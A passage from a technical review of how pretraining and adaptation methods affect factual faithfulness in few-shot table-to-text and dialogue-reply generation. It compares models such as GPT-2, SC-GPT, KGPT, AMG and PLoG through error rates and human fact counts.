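With 200 examples, pretraining raised the score from 15.3 to 36.1. Both models had the same architecture, which rules out most other explanations, but this comparison overstates the practical benefit. A 12-layer Transformer without pretraining is a poor choice for learning from 200 sentences, and it scored below even a hand-written template (16.3). Someone with no pretrained model would use the smaller network, and the pretrained model beat that by 14.8 points instead of 20.8.

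If pretraining matters more when data are scarcer, the gap between the matched models should grow as the training set shrinks. When the training set shrank from 500 examples to 50, the gap grew from 18.5 to 27.2 points for books and from 18.5 to 24.5 for songs, but fell from 23.1 to 19.1 for biographies.

These results all use BLEU, and a higher BLEU score may not mean fewer errors. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) reports that adapting models to ToTTo could bring their outputs closer to the references without necessarily reducing factual errors. In a manually checked sample, fine-tuning made models swap one name for another more often.

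Chen and colleagues did have people count facts. Three crowd workers checked each of 500 biographies against its infobox, using models trained on 200 examples:

| Text | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|
| References | 4.25 | 0.84 |
| Pretrained model | 3.64 | 1.12 |
| Pretrained model, no copy penalty | 3.54 | 1.30 |
| Smaller network | 2.57 | 2.17 |

The last column was originally labeled "contradicting" facts, but the workers also counted facts missing from the table, so it covers both intrinsic and extrinsic errors. The pretrained model and the smaller network stated almost the same number of facts in total, 4.76 and 4.74, so the pretrained model didn't avoid errors by stating fewer facts. About 24% of its facts were unsupported, compared with 46% for the smaller network and 17% for the references. The copy penalty explains little of this difference, since the pretrained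 model did nearly as well without it.

In one example, the infobox of Andri Ibo, an Indonesian footballer, lists him as a defender for the club Persipura Jayapura. The smaller network repeated his name, gave his birth date and called him "a international cricketer". The pretrained model called him an Indonesian defender and named the club correctly. "Cricketer" is an intrinsic error because it contradicts the infobox, and a network that had learned to copy his position from the infobox would have avoided it.

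These counts are good evidence that the whole system made fewer errors than the best alternative without a pretrained decoder. They are weaker evidence about pretraining itself, because the workers did not check the output of the matched model trained from scratch. That model probably made many errors, given its BLEU score of 15.3.

The data were also cleaner than ordinary WikiBio. Chen and colleagues removed examples whose references contained rare words missing from the infobox, because they considered this divergence a separate problem. Their filter would remove a reference like Lino's, which contains "Bonanno". The remaining references still averaged 0.84 unsupported facts each, so the small training set was still partly noisy.

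Chen and colleagues ran a separate comparison on the original WikiBio data, where the pretrained model's BLEU score with 200 examples was 25.4 instead of 36.1. Some of the drop may be because BLEU penalizes faithful outputs when the references diverge from the source data. The model still beat Pivot, an earlier system that also learned from a large collection of biographical text without tables, which scored 16.8. The comparison did not include fact counts, so it doesn't show whether pretraining reduces errors when the data are both small and noisy.

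### Fifty replies per domain

Peng and colleagues measured errors more directly, though on a different task, phrasing an assistant's replies. Their benchmark, FewShotWOZ, has seven domains with about 50 training examples each. They compared three systems:

- SC-LSTM, the recurrent network that Wen and colleagues introduced in 2015, trained from scratch on the examples for one domain.
- GPT-2 with 345 million weights, fine-tuned on the same examples.
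- SC-GPT, which is the same GPT-2 with extra training on about 400,000 dialogue examples from other domains before fine-tuning.

The slot error rates, in per cent, were:

| Domain | SC-LSTM | GPT-2 | SC-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 48.0 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
| Laptops | 80.5 | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| Hotels | 31.5 | 11.5 | 2.8 |
| Televisions | 64.6 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Attractions | 367.1 | 21.1 | 12.7 |
| Trains | 189.9 | 19.3 | 7.7 |
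| Taxis | 61.5 | 9.5 | 3.6 |
| Average | 120.4 | 13.7 | 5.4 |

Omissions can account for at most 100 of the 367 points in SC-LSTM's error rate for attractions, so at least 267 must come from redundant items. Most of the errors in that domain were therefore additions, though some of these may have been repetitions rather than invented facts.

Two outlying domains dominate SC-LSTM's average, so the medians, 65% for SC-LSTM and 12% for GPT-2, describe a typical domain better than the averages of 120% and 14%. SC-GPT's median was 4%. The order of the systems was the same in every domain, so the result does not depend on the outliers.

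Peng and colleagues also generated five replies to each input and kept the one with the lowest slot error rate, so the published rates are lower than a single reply would give. If half of a model's replies contained an error, and the errors were independent, all five replies would contain one only about 3% of the time. A working assistant could select replies the same way, because it has the list of items each reply should contain.

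Human raters ranked the systems in the same order, with smaller differences. On a scale from 1 to 3 for including all the required information, SC-LSTM scored 2.29, GPT-2 2.54, SC-GPT 2.64 and human-written replies 2.92. These ratings measured omissions, so a reply could get full marks and still contain an invented item.

Some of GPT-2's remaining errors were inventions. Given a laptop's name, memory, drive and weight, it omitted the memory and added that the machine "is used for business computing". SC-LSTM, which had no pretraining on web text, added the same phrase for the same laptop, so the phrase probably came from the 50 training examples rather than from GPT-2's pretraining. If so, pretraining did not stop GPT-2 from learning a common phrase from the task data and using it where the input did not support it.

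### Plain text or task-like data?

Comparing GPT-2 with SC-GPT is a fair test of the extra dialogue data, since the two models have the same architecture and general pretraining. The extra data cut the average slot error rate from 13.7% to 5.4%, a drop of about 60%. Most of this gain came on unfamiliar inputs. In the restaurant domain, the rate fell from 17.4% to 5.0% for combinations of items that did not occur in the training examples, and from 3.3% to 1.1% for combinations that did.

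The larger improvement from SC-LSTM to GPT-2 is harder to interpret, because GPT-2 is pretrained and is also a large Transformer, while SC-LSTM is a small recurrent network. Peng and colleagues did not train the GPT-2 architecture from scratch or give SC-LSTM the 400,000 dialogue examples, so we can't tell from their results whether pretraining on plain text caused most of the improvement.

*Meta-Learning for Low-resource Natural Language Generation in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Mi, Huang and colleagues, 2019) did something close to the latter in an earlier experiment. It used SC-LSTM throughout and changed only the training. One version was trained on the target domain alone. Another was first trained in the ordinary way on all the other domains, then fine-tuned on the target.

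Their own method, a form of meta-learning, also used the other domains but practised the fine-tuning itself. It repeatedly drew two sets of 200 examples, $D$ and $D'$, from one domain. A trial update on $D$ gave temporary weights,

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_D(\theta)$$

and the algorithm then changed the original weights $\theta$ so as to lower the loss of $\theta'$ on $D'$. The aim was to find starting weights from which a small amount of fine-tuning would work well. With 200 examples from the target domain, the slot error rates were:

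| Target domain | Target domain only | Other domains first | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractions | 41.8% | 23.2% | 4.3% |
| Hotels | 40.9% | 31.0% | 2.2% |
| Booking | 46.7% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| Trains | 44.9% | 40.4% | 23.3% |

A small network with no general pretraining can therefore reach low error rates in some domains if it has enough related task data and a suitable training method. Pretraining on broad text is not the only way to get good starting weights. The results also cast doubt on the 367% error rate for attractions in FewShotWOZ, which used the same kind of network and replies from the same source. The test sets differ, and FewShotWOZ had 50 training examples rather than 200, but the contrast suggests that SC-LSTM largely failed to train in that domain.

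Mi and colleagues also tested the network on the new domain before any fine-tuning. For attractions, its slot error rate was 11.6% and its BLEU score was 0.30. Fine-tuning on 200 examples after ordinary training raised the BLEU score to 0.49 but doubled the slot error rate to 23.2%. For hotels and booking, too, fine-tuning made the output more like the references but less accurate about the input.

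The missing comparison between plain text and no pretraining, with errors counted, comes from Google. Kale and Roy (2020), in *Machine Translation Pre-training for Data-to-Text Generation*, generated Czech sentences about restaurants from English data. They pretrained one Transformer on 114 million separate English and Czech sentences, by hiding part of each sentence and training the model to restore it. They pretrained another on the same sentences arranged as 57 million translation pairs. A third model started from random weights. Their slot error rate is the share of outputs that omit at least one value, so it ignores additions:

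| Starting point | 100 examples | 1,000 | All 3,569 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 78.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% |
| Plain text | 78.7% | 66.2% | 24.8% |
| Translation | 31.8% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

With 100 examples, pretraining on plain text made no difference to the error rate. It helped greatly only on the full dataset, so its advantage shrank when data was scarce. Pretraining on translation helped at every dataset size. Both models learned from the same sentences, so the translation model's advantage must come from its task, which was to translate the sentences rather than restore them.

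The model trained from scratch had one layer and the pretrained ones had six, but Kale and Roy found that larger models trained from scratch did no better. The task is also harder than copying English values into English sentences, because "dinner" has to be translated into Czech and a restaurant's name takes different endings in different sentences. Of 200 values that never occurred in the training data, the plain-text model expressed none correctly, and it often wrote values it had seen in training instead. The translation model expressed 91.5% correctly.

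When Kale and Roy replaced the values with placeholders to be filled in later, the plain-text model's error rate on the full dataset fell from 24.8% to 1.1%. Its errors therefore came mostly from transferring values, not from writing the sentences around them. This may explain why Chen and colleagues got better results with so few examples, since their copy switch gave GPT-2 a direct way to transfer values. A model that has learned to write from plain text may still need more than 100 examples to learn to connect its writing to the input.

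### How much can a small network catch up?

Better use of the task data may also provide some of the advantage of pretraining. In *Best Practices for Data-Efficient Modeling in NLG*, Arun, Batra and colleagues at Facebook (2020) compared a small recurrent network with BART, an English model pretrained to restore damaged text. They trained both on a few hundred examples of an assistant's replies. To get more from these examples, they randomly replaced interchangeable values in each one, so that a reminder to buy milk became a reminder to go shopping or to run.

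For replies about reminders, the small network was trained on 739 examples, and 47.3% of its outputs were acceptable on 150 difficult test cases. Replacing values raised this to 84.0%, and BART with the same replacements reached 86.7%, so most of the improvement came without pretraining. For replies about the time, with 863 training examples, the small network scored 96.7% with replacement and BART scored 98.0%.

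BART had a larger lead in the alarm domain, which had the fewest examples. After training on 188 examples, it produced 90.7% acceptable replies, compared with 77.3% for the small network with replacement and 286 examples. This is consistent with pretraining mattering most when data are scarce, though the domains also differ in complexity. "Acceptable" meant correct and grammatical, so replies could fail for reasons other than grounding errors. The researchers rated the replies themselves.

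Pretraining also made training more reliable. Arun and colleagues trained each model five times and published its best score on an automatic check of the reply's structure. For reminders, the scores of the small network with replacement had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across the five runs, compared with 1.6 for BART. The best scores do not show this difference, which matters to anyone who can train only once.

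The final system did not need the pretrained weights. Arun and colleagues used BART to write replies for unlabelled inputs, kept those that passed the structural check, and trained the small network on them together with the human-written examples. After further training on the human-written examples, the small network gave acceptable replies about reminders 94.0% of the time, more often than BART did.

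### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

A pretrained model can also learn from examples placed in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Madotto, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models as Few-Shot Learner for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, tried this on FewShotWOZ with GPT-2 models of three sizes. The average slot error rates were:

| Model | 5 examples | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million weights | 68.1% | 73.3% | 67.2% |
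| GPT-2, 762 million weights | 55.3% | 50.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 49.6% | 42.6% | 45.9% |

The best error rate, 42.6%, is about three times the 13.7% that Peng and colleagues got by fine-tuning a much smaller GPT-2. For hotels, even the largest prompted model made more errors than SC-LSTM did after training from scratch. GPT-2's input length limited prompts to 20 examples, which may explain part of the gap but is probably not the main cause, since going from 10 to 20 examples did not help the largest model. For GPT-2, at least, general pretraining alone did not keep the output faithful to the input, and fine-tuning on a few dozen examples greatly reduced errors.

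Newer models soon did better on a similar task. Reed, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Jurassic is (almost) All You Need*, prompted two models with ten examples each to turn facts about films, music, television and sport into conversation. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion weights, expressed 77% of the facts it was given, and Jurassic-1, with 178 billion, expressed 89%. Three experts also checked the outputs for claims that were not in the given facts. They found false ones in 11% of GPT-Neo's outputs and 9% of Jurassic-1's, and true ones in 22% of GPT-Neo's and 9% of Jurassic-1's.

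The mix of false and true additions was different for video games. Jurassic-1 made false additions in only 2% of its outputs, compared with 12% for GPT-Neo, but made true ones in 29%, compared with 16%. Reed and colleagues called the true additions "good hallucinations", which makes sense for a chatbot. They are still errors if the output must be faithful to the input, and by that standard Jurassic-1 did no better than GPT-Neo here.

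By 2025, prompting no longer produced error rates as high as GPT-2's. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), six experts annotated descriptions of small sets of facts from the WebNLG benchmark. They found facts the data didn't support in 5% of the outputs from a prompted Llama 3.3 and 40% of those from BART. They found none in 100 outputs from a rule-based generator that language-model agents wrote.

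BART is pretrained, so this comparison does not measure the effect of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) doesn't measure it either, because it compares prompted models such as GPT-5 mini with a fine-tuned T5-large, an older pretrained model. Studies like these are more useful for choosing how to adapt a pretrained model than for deciding whether to use one.

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* complicates the lesson of SC-GPT, that task-like data from other domains reduces errors. In its tests, a prompted model with 1.7 billion parameters made an average of 0.53 uncheckable statements per output in domains for which it had no training examples. Fine-tuning it on data-to-text examples from other domains raised the average to 0.70. Only training on a larger model's outputs lowered it, to 0.05, and this version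 also covered more of the input than the other two.

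## How have pretrained models been adapted to report tables faithfully from few examples?

Pretraining on ordinary text teaches a model to write sentences, but not to take every statement from a table's cells. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers tried two main ways of teaching this with few or no reference texts. Some changed the fine-tuning, by adding losses or components or by training fewer weights. Others added a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning that trained the model on large numbers of tables or graphs of facts. Both approaches raised BLEU and PARENT scores, but few teams asked people to check the output, and the human judges did not always agree with the scores.

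### Matching words to cells

Gong, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *TableGPT*, used the same sets of 50 to 500 infoboxes as the model with the copy switch. They left the switch out, because they feared that changing GPT-2's structure would damage what it had learned from text. Instead, they wrote each table out as short sentences, such as "name is james beattie", and trained GPT-2 to continue with a description. They also added two losses to the usual one:

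$$L = L_{LM} + 0.2\,L_{SR} + 0.2\,L_{CM}$$

$L_{LM}$ is the usual language-modeling loss on the reference text. For $L_{SR}$, a small classifier predicts which attribute a value belongs to from GPT-2's internal representation of each word in the value. For example, it should predict "position" from "striker". This trains GPT-2 to retain the table's structure after the table has been converted to plain text.

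$L_{CM}$ measures how far the words of the table are from the words of the output:

$$L_{CM} = \min_{T} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} T_{ij}\, d(x_i, y_j)$$

Here $d(x_i, y_j)$ is the distance between the embeddings of table word $x_i$ and output word $y_j$, and $T_{ij}$ is how much of $x_i$ the algorithm pairs with $y_j$. The algorithm searches for the pairing that uses up every word with the smallest total distance. If the output has the right birth date, each part of the date pairs with itself at zero distance. If the date is wrong, some of its parts have no identical partner and the loss rises. The loss covers only words that occur in both the table and the reference, so, like the copy penalty, it does little to stop the model from adding an occupation that the table lacks.

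With 100 biographies, TableGPT scored 34.5 BLEU, compared with 29.5 for the copy-switch model. But GPT-2 without TableGPT's extra losses scored 32.9, so most of the gain came from writing the table out as sentences and dropping the switch.

Three graduate students then counted facts in the output for 100 tables from each domain, again with models trained on 100 examples. For biographies, TableGPT's output contained 3.67 supported and 0.60 unsupported facts per sentence, compared with 3.20 and 0.96 for the copy switch. The unsupported share was 14% for TableGPT, 23% for the copy switch and 8% for the references. For books and songs, the differences were small and not statistically significant. The students did not check GPT-2 without the extra losses, so the counts can't show whether the losses made the biographies more faithful. Gong and colleagues also did not train the same architecture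 from random weights.

### Keeping track of the cells

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Attend, Memorize and Generate*, tried to make the model rely on the table while it writes. In one of their examples, GPT-2 added the middle name "kelly" and the nationality "american" to the infobox details of the runner Robert Kiprono Cheruiyot. Their system, AMG, starts from UniLM, a pretrained Transformer with 110 million weights, and adds a memory with one vector for each slot (an attribute and its value). At each step, the model averages its ordinary attention to words with a second attention to these slots.

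When the model finishes writing out a value, it updates the memory vector of every slot $j$:

$$m_j^{\text{new}} = m_j^{\text{old}} + z_j\,\big(u_j - m_j^{\text{old}}\big)$$

The candidate vector $u_j$ is computed from the old vector and the values written so far, and the gate $z_j$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old vector to replace. This lets the model record that the name has already been used and the birth date comes next.

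To counter stock phrases, the slot attention also ignores words that the model has just written from the same slot. After the day and month of a birth date, for example, it has to use the table for the year instead of continuing from the preceding words. But the ordinary attention still includes those words, and no separate loss penalizes words that the table doesn't support. The model is trained in the usual way, by restoring hidden words in the reference.

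A few hundred examples are too few to train AMG's new components, so Zhao and colleagues first trained the whole model to fill in hidden words in tables without reference texts. They used about 500,000 infoboxes of people from WikiBio, 26,000 tables about songs and 17,000 about books. After fine-tuning on 50 biographies, AMG scored 43.6 on PARENT, compared with 35.8 for UniLM and 37.7 for BART.

The human counts were less favourable. Three annotators compared the output for 100 tables with the tables themselves:

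| Text | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|
| References | 3.87 | 1.71 |
| UniLM | 3.92 | 1.65 |
| BART | 4.02 | 1.53 |
| AMG | 4.02 | 1.75 |

AMG stated as many supported facts as BART and slightly more unsupported ones. It did not improve even on UniLM in this respect, although it was designed for faithfulness and had the best PARENT scores. In a separate test with 50 training examples, annotators rated AMG 4.11 out of 5 overall on average and BART 3.87, but these ratings also covered grammar and naturalness. With 500 examples, the difference was not significant.

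These counts also show how much human judges' standards vary. In sentences from the same collection, Zhao and colleagues' annotators found 1.71 unsupported facts per reference, Gong and colleagues' found 0.36 in biographies, and the crowd workers who judged the copy switch found 0.84. Readers can therefore use human counts to compare models within a study, but not across studies.

The baselines' automatic scores vary just as much. With 500 biographies, plain GPT-2 scored 24.3 BLEU in Zhao and colleagues' experiments and 45.3 in Gong and colleagues'. A new design can look impressive when compared with a badly trained pretrained model.

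### Leaving the pretrained weights alone

Fine-tuning a large model on 50 examples can make it overfit and forget some of what it learned in pretraining. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Table-to-Text Generation with Prefix-Controlled Generator*, avoided this by freezing all the weights of BART-large and training only small additions to it. The main addition is a prefix, a sequence of 30 trained vectors that BART treats as if they were words in front of the table. In each attention head, the prefix vectors $P_k$ and $P_v$ join the keys $K$ and values $V$ computed from the input:

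$$\text{head} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[P_k : K]^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)[P_v : V]$$

$Q$ represents the words gathering information, $d_k$ is the vector size, and the colon joins two sequences end to end. Every word can therefore attend to the prefix, which steers the frozen model towards describing tables. Luo and colleagues also added adapters, small trainable layers that run in parallel with BART's own.

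A separate network, the content planner, chooses which attributes to mention and in what order. It learns from which table values each reference mentions and where. For a novel, it might produce the plan "Name Country Author Published", which is placed before the table in BART's input. For Frank Lino, a plan could list only the caption, birth date and birthplace, because the table has no occupation field. But the plan guides BART's output without restricting it, so BART could still add an occupation.

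With 100 examples, Luo and colleagues removed the additions one after another and measured PARENT:

| Version | Biographies | Books | Songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48.3 | 46.2 | 45.7 |
| Without the plan | 47.2 | 44.8 | 44.5 |
| Without the plan and adapters | 46.0 | 44.5 | 44.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of BART | 41.4 | 43.4 | 42.4 |

For biographies, training a prefix instead of BART's own weights added 4.6 points, and the planner added only 1.1. The planner put the right attribute in the right position 53% of the time when trained on 50 examples and 64% when trained on 500.

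The results fit the idea that pretraining provides useful knowledge that ordinary fine-tuning on few examples can damage. But facts recalled from pretraining can also raise the PARENT score if they match the reference.

Freezing the weights did not work well with every design. When Luo and colleagues added the copy switch to a frozen BART and trained it on 50 biographies, it scored 35.2 on PARENT, below the 37.8 of ordinary fine-tuning. They found that the words the switch copied were far from the right ones.

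Three postgraduates also checked 100 sentences from models trained on 500 examples. They counted supported facts, which appeared in both the table and the reference, and unsupported facts, which contradicted the table or were missing from it. Supported facts made up 75% of the total for the full system, 73% for T5 (a Google model pretrained on web text) with an ordinary prefix, and 62% for GPT-2 with the copy switch. The full system, which includes a planner, was thus only slightly better than T5 with the simpler prefix, and the two used different pretrained models. The paper tested no version with random weights, which would make little sense for a method that freezes them.

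Even the example Luo and colleagues chose to illustrate their method contains a mistake. The infobox of a Portuguese footballer gives his name as Edinho Júnior and his full name as Edon Júnior Viegas Amaral. Their system generated "edinho júnior viegas amaral", which mixes the two names.

### Practising on graphs before fine-tuning

In *KGPT*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2020) compared the same architecture with and without pretraining, and asked people to judge the results. They collected Wikipedia sentences containing at least three links, looked up the linked subjects in Wikidata, a database of facts, and paired each sentence with a graph of the facts they found. This produced many bad pairs. For example, the database entries for Italy and Germany don't support the sentence "He was born in Italy and raised in Germany."

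To filter out divergent pairs, Chen, Su and colleagues measured the overlap between each sentence's words and the entries around its linked subjects, and kept sentences with an average overlap above 0.13. This left 1.8 million pairs. They set the threshold low because a stricter one would have made the corpus much smaller, so some divergent pairs remained.

Their model has an encoder for graphs or tables and a decoder with a copy mechanism. They started it from random weights, trained it to write the sentence for each graph, and then fine-tuned it on the target task. KGPT therefore never learned from ordinary text without data. Its BLEU scores are below, along with those of the same network without pretraining and of GPT-2, which learned from web text and received each table written out with a template:

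| Benchmark | Training examples | No pretraining | GPT-2 | KGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | about 42 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| WikiBio | 50 | 0.2 | 19.6 | 24.5 |
| WebNLG | about 170 | 0.6 | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| WikiBio | 500 | 9.7 | 30.8 | 30.1 |
| WebNLG | about 1,700 | 5.9 | 35.3 | 41.2 |
| E2E | about 2,100 | 57.8 | 59.9 | 61.5 |

Without pretraining, the network produced gibberish from a few dozen examples. It needed about 8,000 biographies to reach a BLEU score of 30, compared with 500 after pretraining. The ratio was also about 15 to 1 on the other two benchmarks. The pretrained model could also describe WebNLG graphs with no task examples. Its BLEU score of about 14 was poor, but GPT-2 scored 0.3.

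In the human test, crowd workers sorted 100 WebNLG outputs from each version by whether they invented facts, only omitted some, or were accurate. The pretrained versions invented facts less often and were accurate more often, though Chen, Su and colleagues show the result only as a bar chart. This is some of the most direct evidence that pretraining reduces grounding errors, since the networks differed only in their starting weights. However, they were pretrained only on turning data into text.

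### Broad text or more of the same?

AMG and KGPT both improved after training on data that resembled their test data, so their gains may be weak evidence about broad pretraining. Luo and colleagues made this objection to AMG. Its training infoboxes and test biographies both come from WikiBio, and someone who has only 50 examples of a new kind of table is unlikely to have half a million more tables without descriptions. Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the few-shot tables from the extra data, so AMG should not have trained on the test tables, but it had trained on many others with the same attributes.

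Zhao and colleagues' comparison of components suggests that the extra tables mattered a lot. With 500 biographies, AMG had a PARENT score of 51.9, UniLM had 49.6, and a version of AMG labeled "without extra" had 49.8. The label is not defined, but if it means that this version skipped the extra pretraining, slot attention and memory added only 0.2 points over UniLM without it. The components may have needed those tables to learn anything, however, and no version had the extra tables without any new component.

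AMG's gains over UniLM only partly follow the number of tables in each domain, which suggests that training on similar tables doesn't fully explain them. With 50 examples, AMG beat UniLM by 7.8 PARENT points on people, 5.1 on books and 1.9 on songs, although its earlier training included more tables about songs than about books. With 500 examples, the gains were between 2.3 and 2.7 points in all three domains, even though that training included about twenty times as many tables about people as about songs.

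The same question applies to KGPT, since its pretraining sentences and WikiBio's both came from Wikipedia. Chen, Su and colleagues removed the first paragraphs of biographies from their corpus. They also checked that it contained none of the facts in WebNLG, though it contained 31% of the people, places and things those facts describe. These precautions rule out simple copying of the test data, but pretraining may still have included other information about the same subjects.

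With the fewest training examples, KGPT's lead over GPT-2 was larger on E2E (17.3 points) than on WebNLG (13.8) or WikiBio (4.9). E2E contains short descriptions of restaurants, which have little to do with Wikipedia, so familiar subjects are unlikely to be the main reason for KGPT's success. Pretraining on the task probably mattered more, much as the extra dialogue data did for SC-GPT. On WikiBio, GPT-2 caught up by 200 examples, which suggests that pretraining on general text can replace pretraining on the task once there is enough task data.

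Xian, Li and colleagues, in *Unified Denoising Pretraining and Finetuning for Data and Texts*, compared broad and task-like pretraining within one architecture. They used mBART50, a translation model for 50 languages, and gave it different starting weights before fine-tuning it on the full training sets. The task-like data came from the KGPT corpus. In one version, the model learned to write the sentence for each graph. In another, it learned to restore damaged graphs and damaged sentences separately, without being shown which belonged together. The BLEU scores were:

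| Pretraining | WebNLG | E2E |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.16 | 64.25 |
| Graphs paired with sentences | 62.58 | 66.34 |
| Graphs and sentences restored separately | 63.24 | 67.56 |
| General text and translation (mBART50) | 65.25 | 68.85 |
| mBART50, then graphs and sentences | 65.43 | 68.17 |

Broad pretraining beat both kinds of task-like pretraining. Adding graph pretraining afterwards raised BLEU by 0.2 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 0.7 on the other. This is the best evidence here that breadth can matter more than similarity to the task, but it has three limitations. The broad corpus was much larger than the task-like one, which had roughly 700,000 graphs and sentences. mBART50 had also been trained on translation, which Kale and Roy found much more useful than plain text for transferring values. Finally, Xian and colleagues measured only BLEU on full datasets, so it is unknown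 whether the same ranking holds for grounding errors or with 50 examples.

Pre-training on the same few examples used for fine-tuning can help more than pre-training on a larger set from the same domain. Han and Shareghi (2022), in *Self-supervised Graph Masking Pre-training for Graph-to-Text Generation*, hid facts in WebNLG graphs and trained T5-large to restore them before fine-tuning. With 5% of the training set, fine-tuning alone gave a BLEU score of 48.5. Pre-training first on the graphs in the other 95% raised the score to 50.7, while pre-training on the graphs in the same 5% raised it to 52.8. They did not measure faithfulness.

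Retrieval can also expose a model to similar data. *Few-Shot Table-to-Text Generation with Prototype Memory* describes a system that searches for sentences similar to the one it must generate and uses them as examples. Luo and colleagues object that if the search covers Wikipedia, it may return the test references, in which case the task is no longer few-shot.

### Learning to fill gaps

Restoring hidden cells is an easy way to train on tables without references, but it rewards a model for filling in missing facts, which a faithful model should not do. If an infobox's occupation is hidden, the model lowers its loss by guessing it from the rest of the table. Frank Lino's infobox, which lists no occupation, gives the model much the same input, but the correct output leaves the occupation out.

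In *Table-To-Text generation and pre-training with TABT5*, Andrejczuk, Eisenschlos and colleagues at Google (2022) found errors that may come from this. They started from T5 and added embeddings for each cell's row and column. They then hid 15% of the cells in 6.2 million Wikipedia tables and trained the model to restore them. An optional second stage, "ToTTification", used 4 million statements from pages that contained the tables or linked to them. Each statement shared at least one name, number or date with its table, and the model learned to write it from the table and a list of the shared items.

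On ToTTo's development set, T5-base had a PARENT score of 56.0. Training it to restore cells raised the score to 57.7, and adding the statements raised it to 58.0. On the test set, however, adding the statements lowered PARENT from 57.6 to 57.3 while raising BLEU from 48.8 to 49.2. The statements may have taught the model to write more like ToTTo's references without making it more faithful. The comparison with T5 shows the effect of the extra training on tables and the new embeddings, but not of broad pretraining, which every version had. ToTTo is also a large dataset, with 120,000 examples.

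Andrejczuk and colleagues then read 80 outputs that differed from the references. They judged 72.5% acceptable and sorted the rest into bad grammar, wrong answers and hallucinations. In about half of the hallucinations, the model used a related name in an otherwise plausible sentence, such as Washington Wizards for Washington Huskies, even when that name did not appear in the input. They suspect that restoring hidden cells caused most of these, but they did not do the same analysis for T5, which might make the same mistakes.

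AMG also learned to restore hidden parts of tables, and its output had more unsupported facts than UniLM's (1.75 compared with 1.65). That fits the suspicion, but the difference was small and AMG's other new components could also explain it.

Han and Shareghi give a clearer example from their own model, which was given a graph about the First Battle of Ignacewo, fought in Poland in 1863. The model described the place as "Russian-controlled", which was not in the graph. They present this as an advantage over T5 because the reference also mentions Russia. Although true, the description is an extrinsic error by the standard of faithfulness. The same sentence dated the battle to 11 January, while the reference has 8 May. T5 without the extra training gave no date.

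### Practising on statements that must be true

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *PLoG*, used a training signal that avoids both guessing and divergent references. Their task was to write sentences that require some reasoning over a table, such as how many games took place after a certain date. They had a computer generate logical forms, which are statements in a formal language, and trained BART and T5 to write them from tables before fine-tuning on ordinary sentences. One logical form was

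`eq { 5; count { filter_greater { all_rows; date; August 5, 1972 } } }`

which states that exactly five rows have a date after 5 August 1972. The program starts from one of 35 templates and fills it in from the inside out. It picks a column and a condition, finds the rows that match, counts them, and puts the result into the statement. Each successful attempt therefore gives a statement that the table supports. Liu and colleagues generated between 400,000 and 800,000 of them for each of two benchmarks, using only tables from the benchmark's own training set. The gains cannot come from seeing more tables, which removes one of the confounds in AMG and KGPT.

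Three annotators judged 200 outputs from each model on each benchmark. These are the shares of sentences they rated fluent and fully correct:

| Model | LogicNLG, without logical forms | LogicNLG, with | ContLog, without | ContLog, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 40.5% | 40.0% | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| T5-large | 55.0% | 66.0% | 70.5% | 79.0% |
| BART-large | 49.5% | 67.5% | 56.5% | 74.5% |

The extra training helped in five of the six comparisons, by between 8.5 and 18 percentage points. BLEU did not reflect all of these gains. For T5-large on LogicNLG, BLEU-3, which measures matching sequences of up to three words, stayed at 20.4 while the share of correct sentences rose by 11 points. For T5-base on the same benchmark, the score on one automatic test of whether the table supports a sentence rose from 52.4% to 61.7%, but the human judges saw no improvement.

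Only about half of the logical forms that BART-large wrote for LogicNLG ran and came out true, and most of the failures came from misspelled functions and unmatched brackets. BART-large still gained the most on both benchmarks, so it seems to have learned something about reading tables without learning to write logical forms reliably.

These results are strong evidence that training on logical forms can make a pretrained model more faithful, at least when the sentences involve counting and comparison. They are weaker evidence for small datasets, because the benchmarks have 28,450 and 8,566 training examples. Liu and colleagues also did not try the logical forms on a model without general pretraining. The method works only for facts that a program can compute, and teaching a model to leave out an occupation would require other templates.

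### Newer models

More recent work keeps the idea of a better training signal but uses fewer special components. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral, two families of general language models, without changing their architecture. They used half of the training data for ordinary fine-tuning. For each table in the other half, they produced a deliberately unfaithful text by mixing two models word by word:

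$$y_t^- \sim (1 - \alpha_t)\, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}^-, c) + \alpha_t\, p_{LM}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}^-)$$

The fine-tuned model $p_{\theta_0}$ receives the table $c$, while the original pretrained model $p_{LM}$ predicts each word from the preceding words alone. At each step, $\alpha_t$ is 1 with a fixed probability $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, and its value determines which model generates the next word. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, about half the words come from the pretrained model. The resulting text is fluent but strays from the table, much as a model's output does when it completes a stock phrase.

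Then they trained the model to prefer the reference $y$ to the unfaithful text $y^-$:

$$r(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid c) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid c)$$

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y) - r(y^-)\,]\big)$$

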